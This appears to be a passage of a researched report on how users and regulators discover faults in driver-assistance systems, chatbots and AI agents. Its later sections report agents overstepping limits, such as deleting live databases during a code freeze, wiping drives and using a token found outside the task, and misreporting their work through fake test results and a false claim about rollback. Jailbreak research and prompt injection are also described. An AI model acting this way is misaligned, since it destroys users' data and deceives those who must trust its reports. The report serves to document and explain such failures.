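Mukherjee and colleagues take the 2022 interviews to show that misuse comes from such conditions and not from recklessness. The interviews don't support such a firm conclusion. Nordhoff and colleagues say they did not systematically investigate why drivers broke the rules, or whether they did so knowingly, and strapping a tungsten bar to a steering wheel is a deliberate act. But misleading names and poor explanations could well explain why some drivers used Autopilot on the wrong roads.

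The paper also cites research on 26 professional safety drivers, who coped with defective software by steering or braking early and by swapping tips with colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues mention researcher Jack Stilgoe's warning that such workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. Owners' workarounds could do the same. An owner who always takes over before one awkward junction has found a failure, but the regulator can't investigate it unless the owner reports it.

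### From complaint to recall

In the United States, owners can report a fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Its Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in these complaints, press reports and manufacturers' crash reports. Since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was in use.

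If the office suspects a defect, it can open a preliminary evaluation, asking the manufacturer for data and judging how widespread and dangerous the problem is. It may then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which is a more detailed investigation. NHTSA must take that step before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). A manufacturer may voluntarily recall its cars earlier. For a software fault, the recall is often an update that the car downloads, so the owner doesn't have to visit a garage.

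NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a preliminary evaluation on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2.9 million cars. The office had found 58 incidents, 44 of them in owners' complaints. Most were of three types:

| What the car did, or tried to do | Owner complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through a red light, or misread the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
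| Entered an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or turned the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints described more than one of these failures, so the rows overlap. NHTSA does not separate drivers who were testing the car from drivers on ordinary trips, who may have filed many of the complaints.

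Only 3 of the 44 complaints involved a crash, compared with 11 of the 14 incidents from other sources. Owners mainly add reports of failures that didn't end in a crash and so don't appear in companies' crash reports, such as a car that started across a red light and stopped when the driver braked. But a complaint is one person's account, and the owner usually can't supply the car's internal records to back it up.

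Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA's staff worked with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. A failure that recurs at a known place is much easier to investigate than a one-off. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the issue at that junction, but the cause may also have existed elsewhere.

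Because the driver is responsible for a Level 2 car, Tesla could argue that an attentive driver would have stopped it from breaking the law. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the car acted too suddenly for the driver to intervene. In some incidents it seemed to move into an oncoming lane with little notice, and in others it stopped at a red light and then drove on before the light turned green. Some owners complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

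At least one of these faults had been reported before. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta and warned in the recall notice that they might go straight through a junction from a turn-only lane. Tesla issued a software update as the remedy. Two and a half years later NHTSA was counting complaints of the same behaviour, though the cause may have been different because the software had changed so much in between.

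### Where the traffic-violation case stands

By 3 December 2025 the number of owner complaints had risen to 62, and NHTSA also had 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Publicity about the investigation may explain some of the rise, and complaint counts alone don't show how often the system fails. In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed to calculate a failure rate, including the miles its customers had driven each month with FSD switched on.

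For each incident, NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version and the time between any warning and the violation. For each crash, it also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. NHTSA also asked how far the owner had previously driven with FSD, which could help show whether the failures mostly happen to beginners. NHTSA can legally require Tesla to provide this information, most of which is not available to owners who make complaints.

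Getting this information took months. The answers were due on 19 January 2026, but Tesla asked for more time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Tesla had searched its files for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, and many of the results were irrelevant. It still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. It expected to prepare detailed answers for ten incidents a week, so the 80 reports in NHTSA's letter alone would take eight weeks.

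NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February and then, as Electrek (2026) reported, extended it again. In March it gave Tesla until 17 April to finish the crash timelines, according to a later NHTSA memo under the same title. There has been no sign since of an upgrade, a closure or a recall, so in December 2026 the case still appears to be a preliminary evaluation. FSD has kept changing, and TribLive noted that Tesla issued an update the week news of the investigation came out, so any conclusion NHTSA reaches will have to specify which versions it applies to.

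### A failure that owners did not report

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility has gone further. Electrek reported that it began in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then NHTSA had nine crashes on file, seven from company crash reports or the media and two from Tesla during the investigation. NHTSA lists no owner complaints for the upgraded case.

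FSD relies on cameras alone. In 2021 Tesla began phasing out radar and added software that is supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog has blinded the cameras, and to warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, that software either missed the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

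A driver can easily see that a car has run a red light, but it is much harder to tell that the cameras have lost sight of the road when no warning appears. On an empty road, the car keeps driving normally, so the failure becomes visible only when there is something ahead to hit. Owners may have driven through glare many times without knowing that the cameras couldn't see the road, which would explain why nobody complained. Curious drivers would also have trouble testing for this failure unless they put an obstacle in the road.

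Company reports can also be late or incomplete. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until late June 2024. The day after submitting the report, Tesla began work on an update to the detection software. It later estimated that this update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported as a result. A separate federal inquiry is looking at how Tesla reports crashes.

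The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million cars. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). No recall has followed so far.

In April 2024, NHTSA also opened an investigation into BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free highway system, after two fatal nighttime collisions with stationary vehicles. It upgraded the investigation in January 2025. As with glare, owners would rarely discover this failure in ordinary driving, because few encounter a stopped car in a dark highway lane, and those who do may not survive to report it.

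### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a popular YouTuber and former NASA engineer, published a video called *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?* He tested a Tesla Model Y against a car equipped with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Both had to stop for a child-sized dummy in several situations, including thick fog and heavy spray. For the last test, Rober's team built a foam wall across the road and painted it to look like the road continuing. The Tesla hit the dummy in the fog and the spray and drove through the wall, while the lidar car stopped each time.

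Viewers quickly objected that the title described a self-driving car but the Tesla was running Autopilot, the older highway system. Some doubted that Autopilot was on at all, because the display showed it switching off just before the impact. Rober then released longer footage showing that Autopilot was on during the approach and switched off a fraction of a second before the car reached the wall. The footage counters the charge that he had driven into the wall himself, but it doesn't show why Autopilot switched off or how FSD would have performed. Critics also pointed out that the lidar company Luminar, which had supplied the other car, stood to gain from the result.

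Kyle Paul, who makes videos about Teslas, repeated the wall test with FSD later that month. A Model Y with an older onboard computer did not stop, and Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck with a newer computer and newer software detected the wall and stopped, so it was too broad to conclude from Rober's video that Teslas drive into painted walls. Because the two vehicles differed in several ways, the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

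Nobody is likely to meet a painted wall on the way to work. The fog and spray tests were less entertaining, but they resemble the conditions in NHTSA's visibility case much more closely. Rober did not discover that problem, which NHTSA had been investigating for five months, and he tested a different system. What a staged test can do is put an obstacle in front of the car on purpose, with a dummy in place of a person. (Some people have staged such tests with real children.)

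A much larger staged test in China produced less favourable results for lidar. In July 2025 the car website Dongchedi published trials of 36 models on a closed stretch of motorway, with hazards such as a stationary lorry at night and a car cutting in. None passed all six motorway tests. Two camera-only Teslas did best, passing five each, ahead of many Chinese cars with lidar. Each car had very few attempts at each hazard, so the ranking is unreliable, but the results suggest that lidar alone is not enough to handle such hazards. Dongchedi could close a road and crash cars into dummies, which few owners could do.

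Chinese carmakers had been recruiting customers to test unfinished driver assistance. Then three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance seconds before it crashed. Weeks later, in April 2025, China's industry ministry reportedly told carmakers to stop these public beta tests.

### Three videos of robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to notice a fault, so reports have to come from passengers and people on the street. They can file a defect petition, a formal request for NHTSA to investigate. In September 2026 the agency received one alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones, with three links to videos as evidence. On 9 October NHTSA opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries.

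Opening the file does not mean that NHTSA accepts the claim. Under federal rules, the agency must accept or reject a petition within 120 days of its arrival, so a decision is due by about 21 January 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. If the agency grants the petition, it will open a defect investigation, which could lead to a recall. Lambert adds that videos from the June 2025 launch of Tesla's robotaxi service had already shown cars exceeding the speed limit.

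Petitions often fail when they depend on a theory about the cause. In December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition that attributed sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas to an electronic flaw. The agency found no evidence that the flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed, according to *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026). The school-zone petition is easier to support, because speeding is a violation whatever causes it. A video showing the car's speed and the school-zone sign, with a reliable date and time, would be good evidence of speeding.

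## What have users found in chatbots?

Users have found that chatbots flatter people, turn hostile in long conversations, give confident wrong answers to easy questions and drop their safeguards when someone words a forbidden request cleverly. In several cases the developer already had some sign of the problem, from its own testers or an earlier complaint, but acted only after users posted about it.

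### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Users soon complained that the chatbot was praising them for almost anything. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user wrote that the chatbot called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine.

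Some users tested the new behaviour. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and it wrote them. The request was leading, but someone who was ill could have typed the same words.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

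The company then published two explanations. In the first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described the checks it had made before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
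| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test (a few users try the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage) | These users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

OpenAI had good numbers, but a few testers were uneasy. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

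The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI trains a model by rewarding it for better answers, and the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. A model that has learned to please these users will also do well in an A/B test that counts their ratings.

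OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but it had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it. After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to offer some volunteers an early testing phase, and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It gave no figure in either account for how much more often the updated model flattered people, so outsiders know that the problem was bad enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update, but not how large it was.

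### Bing's chatbot in long conversations, 2023

Two years earlier, in February 2023, Microsoft opened a new chat feature in its search engine, Bing, to people on a waiting list, and had to restrain it within days. A Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film would not come out until December 2022, although it also gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and eventually demanded an apology.

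In *Bing*, Willison (2023) decided that the screenshots were probably real and not a prank, because they resembled other people's examples, the Reddit account had an ordinary history, and the technology writer Ben Thompson had described similar behaviour. GeekWire reported that around the same time, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an account of a conversation so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

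Microsoft soon confirmed the general pattern in *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, which said that trouble tended to arise in conversations of 15 or more questions. Microsoft explained that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the messages it received. The company had not fully foreseen that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment, some of them for two hours at a time. The review also reported that 71% of ratings for the new AI answers were positive, so good average ratings hid a serious fault, as they had with GPT-4o.

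In a second post under the title *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per conversation and 50 per user per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. By 8 March it had raised these limits to ten and 120, according to Digital Trends (2023). The limits kept users away from the conditions in which the failure occurred but did not fix it. In Curious_Evolver's case, Bing got the year wrong within the first few messages and became hostile later, so a five-turn limit would have prevented most of the quarrel but not the original mistake.

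Microsoft had already received a warning from India, where it had been testing chat features since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user there complained on its support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Matsakis (2023) writes in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that the customer service representative who replied did not seem to understand the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, later tweeted that there had been no negative feedback of this type, then admitted that his team had missed some cases.

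Fortune (2023) could not confirm the Indian user's screenshots, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new chatbot. A hoax is also unlikely because the complaint dates from November, and the conversations it would have imitated did not become famous until February. The complaint reached Microsoft but not the people deciding whether to release the product.

### Confident errors in Google's AI Overviews

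When Google added AI-written summaries to its search results in May 2024, users shared both real and fake screenshots of them. The real ones included advice to put glue in pizza sauce to make the cheese stick and to eat rocks for their minerals. A Platformer journalist asked about eating rocks and got a recommendation of one to three a day (*Google's AI search setback*).

These errors came from web pages, unlike an ordinary chatbot's inventions. AI Overviews finds pages and summarises them, so it can accurately repeat a bad source. Hardly any serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, but the satirical newspaper The Onion had published a joke on the subject, and a geological software company had copied it to its own site. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum.

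Google said in *AI Overviews* that before launch it had tested the feature with red teaming, samples of typical searches and a trial on some real search traffic. These tests were unlikely to find the rocks answer, because practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread. Google then made more than a dozen changes, including showing fewer summaries for nonsensical searches and relying less on satire and forum posts.

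Google also reported that summaries had broken its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches. This figure covers harmful or obscene summaries but not harmless falsehoods, so it isn't an error rate. It also counts each unique search only once, no matter how many people make it.

Publicity made the glue error harder to remove. In June, Fortune (2024) reported that news coverage of the mistake was appearing in the search results.

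In May 2025, a Reddit user searched Google for "Is it 2025?" and AI Overviews replied that it was 2024. Reporters at Android Authority repeated the search several times and got various wrong answers. Google fixed the error within two days and told Android Authority that it was working on an update for "this type of issue".

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews said that 2027 was not next year. One answer correctly gave the current year as 2026 but gave next year as 2028. Futurism noted that Reddit users had been pointing out the error for some time, and Google had known about this kind of failure for at least seven months. Firstpost reported that Google's chat-style AI Mode, which ran on the newer Gemini 3 model, did not make the same mistake. Bing's chatbot had also got the year wrong in 2023. One likely reason for such errors is that a model learns mostly from text written before the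 current year.

Another fault appeared on 22 May 2026, in Google's AI search. People who searched for "disregard", presumably to see a definition, got a reply such as "Got it" and an offer of further help. *Google’s AI search is so broken* (Peters, 2026) credits a post on X with the discovery. Peters's colleagues at The Verge reproduced the fault and got similar replies for "ignore", which suggested that it affected a class of words. According to Tax Heal, Google said the next day that its summaries were misinterpreting some "action-related queries" and that it was working on a fix.

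There is no public sign that Google knew about this error before the post on X. But the error came from a weakness that engineers already knew about. A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as the same kind of text. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, though in this case nobody had planted any instructions.

### The car wash question

Early in 2026, people were sharing a question for chatbots about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Many chatbots recommended walking because the distance was so short.

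In February Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 wrongly chose walking on the first try. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Only five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were wrong every time. The other 15 gave both right and wrong answers, so two users could honestly post opposite screenshots of the same model. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first try but wrong on all ten repeats. The reason it gave for its one correct answer was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

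Wunderlich's description of the top five models as reliable goes a little beyond the evidence from ten tries, because a model that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. The question may also be harder than it looks. Opper had 10,000 people answer it by choosing between two buttons, and only 71.5% chose driving, though some of the others may not have read it carefully.

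A model's answer also depends on the instructions that come with the question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version with a distance of 100 metres, and the model was wrong in all 20 tries. When Jo told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right in 85% of tries.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), used the newer Sonnet 4.6. With only the short reasoning instruction, the model was right in all 100 tries. When the same instruction was part of two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model was right in none of 20 tries with one prompt and six of 20 with the other. A company that tested the model with only the short instruction could get a perfect score and still release a product that usually failed.

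By May, several leading models could answer the original question. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks found that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 passed, while Grok 4.3 in its automatic mode still failed. But the question was famous by then. In a later run by Opper, a Perplexity model gave the right answer and cited an article about the car wash test. Such an answer doesn't show that the model would notice a similar problem in a question it hadn't seen.

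Models did worse on new questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 new requests that cannot work as stated, padded with numbers that could prompt a calculation. In one kind of request, somebody plans to carry water with a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to carry on in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Opus 4.7 is one of the models that passed the original question.

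Wu and colleagues chose the requests because a model had failed on them, so these figures don't show how often people meet such errors in ordinary use. Companies have released stronger models since the study appeared in July. The leading models no longer get the original question wrong, but the weakness behind it was still there in mid-2026.

Many models that failed had the necessary information, since they gave the right answer when the researchers removed the distracting task and asked about the fact itself. Others identified the problem but carried on anyway, as the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did in 44% of all cases. Developers had reason to expect such failures, because research from 2023 had shown that irrelevant details could mislead language models, but nothing suggests that they knew about the car wash question before users did.

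### ChatGPT's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. In response, OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, but it did not consider the increases especially alarming.

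A few months later, with GPT-5.4, both OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins. OpenAI investigated again and traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which it had trained by rewarding mythical metaphors. The model kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI retired the option, as 9to5Mac explains. As with GPT-4o, a reward meant to improve one thing had changed the model's behaviour more widely.

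Part of the remedy was an instruction to stop mentioning such creatures, which OpenAI put in the system prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, pointed out the instruction on 28 April 2026 in a post that Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

So OpenAI had known about the goblins for five months, and it was a complaint about something vaguer that had led it to them.

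### People who talk models out of their safeguards

Unlike the failures described so far, jailbreaks don't arise from use that a developer might reasonably expect. Inie and colleagues (PLOS One, 2025) found the 28 people mentioned earlier by starting with the most active people in online discussions and asking each for further names. Nearly all the participants were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not, but only four agreed to an interview.

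Most participants tested chatbots in their own time. One asked, "Does it need a purpose?" and another described losing an hour or two to an idea that began as idle curiosity. A third, who was worried about the technology, wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive did not have it under control. Several hoped that someone would hire them to do this testing or enjoyed the attention when a post spread.

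The researchers catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques from nearly 27 hours of recordings. That is a lot for a group that one participant put at no more than about a dozen active people on Twitter. People had thought of all these approaches within about two months of ChatGPT's release, but the study didn't measure how often each one worked, and developers have changed their models many times since. Jailbreaking doesn't require special training. In an experiment with 92 people, cited by Inie and colleagues, users with no technical background also managed it.

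The participants knew less about why their methods worked. Several compared the activity to magic or alchemy, and most kept no organised record of what they had tried, though many thought they should.

Inie and colleagues also point out that the effort needed to make a chatbot misbehave matters more for some harms than for others. Someone who goads a chatbot for twenty turns until it produces an insult is unlikely to be shocked, but if it gives away private information after twenty turns, the effort is little comfort to the person whose information it was.

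### What single-question tests do not measure

Many standard tests ask a model one question in a new conversation and grade the answer. Such a test can catch the rocks answer or the mistake about 2027 if someone thinks to ask the question. It is much less useful for most of the other failures, which depend on what came before a message or on a pattern across many replies. Any one compliment may be deserved, and a single mention of a goblin is just a joke. Bing became hostile during an argument, and Sonnet 4.6 failed the car wash question because of instructions that a product's users normally never see.

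A study by Oxford researchers, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, measured how much the accuracy of chatbots' medical advice can depend on how a case is presented. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them a full written description of a case, but less than 35% of the time when people presented the cases in conversation. The share of correct advice on what to do next, such as calling a doctor, fell from just over 56% to about 44%.

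The models included GPT-4o and were already old when the study appeared, so newer ones may do better. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory, said the chatbots had the medical knowledge but people struggled to get useful advice from them. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter and may leave out the one that would settle the diagnosis, while someone writing a test case knows to include it.

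## What have users found in agents that act for them?

Users have found that agents delete files, emails and databases without being asked, sometimes against explicit instructions, and then give false accounts of what happened. The evidence is mostly single incidents that users described in public, so it shows what agents can do but not how often they do it.

An agent's mistake takes effect at once, unlike a chatbot's bad advice. By the time the user reads about the mistake, the agent has already changed a file, sent an email or spent money.

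When an agent makes a mistake, the user may not notice for hours. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he got everything back because Dropbox, his online storage service, keeps earlier versions of files. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a less lucky case, in which a finished television season could not air because an agent had wiped it from the production server.

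### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", which means making software by describing it to an agent in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, tried the service in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. He enjoyed it at first. He built a prototype in a few hours, and by 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly subscription, but he didn't mind the expense.

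The next day, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported the result of a test of the code, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He then found that it had deleted his company's database.

He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent was to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr's own account, he repeated this eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent responded to empty results from some database queries by running commands that destroyed 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It could do this because Replit used a single database for both testing and the live app, an arrangement SaaStr admits it had never imagined.

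The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not cover databases. On 19 July he tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation, so it had presented a guess as a fact. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent if he had known then what he knew now.

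On 20 July Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it almost immediately. That day Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". In the post, which NDTV reproduces, he also promised a refund and an investigation. Most of what we know comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Masad's reply confirms the deletion.

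Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that this started as a beta. The company also made restoring easier, gave the agent access to the documentation, and worked on a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

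SaaStr thought that the first fix would have prevented the deletion, but that the discussion mode would not enforce a freeze because the agent can make changes again once the user leaves that mode. Replit's documentation has since described a stronger barrier, in which the agent reads live data through a read-only copy and so can't delete the original through that copy, even if it misunderstands its instructions.

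### Access broader than the task needs

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it came across login details that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume held the live database, and the agent deleted it with one request in nine seconds.

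The backups disappeared from view at the same time, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The firms had not chosen to use an agent and had not known that one was working on their data.

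Railway recovered everything, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post that Tom's Hardware reproduces. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps its own offsite disaster backups, even for customers who haven't set any up. Its website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface for programs, which the agent had used, deleted data immediately. Railway has now added the 48-hour delay there too.

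Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with less access existed, but conceded that Railway's website had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Clearer labels could have helped Crane choose better, but a cautious user can easily make the same mistake.

Access to a whole disk can be just as dangerous. In November 2025, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a project's cache of temporary files. According to AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive*, the agent ran a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it, but aimed it at the entire drive. The command included a switch that turns off the confirmation prompt. The user had not approved the command first because the agent was running in Turbo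 mode, according to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, and Google said it was investigating. In July 2026, another user's post on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, reported the loss of a C: drive, though nobody seems to have confirmed that case.

A clear instruction can fail because of something neither the user nor the agent has noticed. In September 2026 a developer reportedly told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project and leave the original alone. Cross reports that the agent deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds, along with the local record of earlier versions. The apparent cause was a directory junction, a Windows folder that links to another folder. If the test copy contained such a link, the agent could have reached the originals while seeming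 to stay inside the copy. Nobody has independently verified the account, but the mechanism is plausible, and better wording would not have helped. Cross recommends letting an agent write only to the files its task requires, which would have blocked the deletion however the agent interpreted the instruction.

### Instructions lost in long sessions

Summer Yue directs research at Meta on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she tried out OpenClaw, a personal agent, on her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and said "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The instruction had worked for weeks on a test inbox. When she connected her much larger main inbox, the agent began deleting her mail.

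Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was working. TechBriefly reports that she lost more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent tried to delete them.

Yue suspected that the size of the inbox caused the problem. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the software around the model may compress the earlier part into a summary, which is called context compaction. If the summary leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", the agent continues without that instruction, and without the user being notified. But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone on X asked whether other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all those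 she could find and might have missed one.

If compaction was the cause, the weeks of success on the test inbox were poor evidence that the agent would work on a larger one, because a small inbox would never have filled the model's memory. Users who want to try an agent safely tend to give it a small job with nothing valuable in it, and such a job is too small to trigger this failure.

Compaction does not explain every ignored instruction. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them, so the rule was still available to the model, at least by then. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a bug in the software meant to enforce the tool's planning mode. An instruction in the prompt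 makes an action less likely, but making it impossible takes a separate control, such as withholding a permission the agent would need.

### False reports of success, and confessions

Lemkin's most worrying discovery may have been the agent's fake reports. Users soon notice a missing database, but they have no reason to look further when they read that a test has passed. The agent also filled a database with records of 4,000 fictional people, which would make an unfinished app appear to work. Replit advertises its service to people who can't read code, and they have few other ways to check the agent's work.

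Agents' accounts of their own mistakes are also unreliable. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. PocketOS's agent listed the principles it had violated, and Crane presented this as a written confession. Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

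A language model produces such an explanation as it does any other answer, from the text in its context, which by then includes an angry user's question. The explanation may be right. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which fits the other facts. But the model could have written an equally fluent explanation if the cause had been different. The false statement about Replit's rollback was also fluent, so a record of the commands is much better evidence.

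IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that OpenClaw also promised Yue that it would not happen again. Such a promise affects later sessions only if the software saves it as an instruction, and OpenClaw had just failed to follow an instruction.

### Obedience to text planted by strangers

No attacker was involved in any of these cases. The security company Cyera counts 188 incidents of this kind in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count doesn't measure how often agents fail, but it does show that there are more cases than the famous ones.

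Attackers can cause the same problems deliberately through prompt injection. An agent hijacked by planted text might send private files to a stranger, buy the wrong product or delete something. The user may think this is an ordinary mistake, or may notice nothing, since an attacker who wants the files has reason to let the agent finish its original task. This makes the failure hard for users to discover, and some companies pay bounties to outsiders who can demonstrate it. If a user notices something odd, the page or message the agent was reading is worth keeping, because the agent may not mention it when explaining what happened.

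### What users and providers can each see

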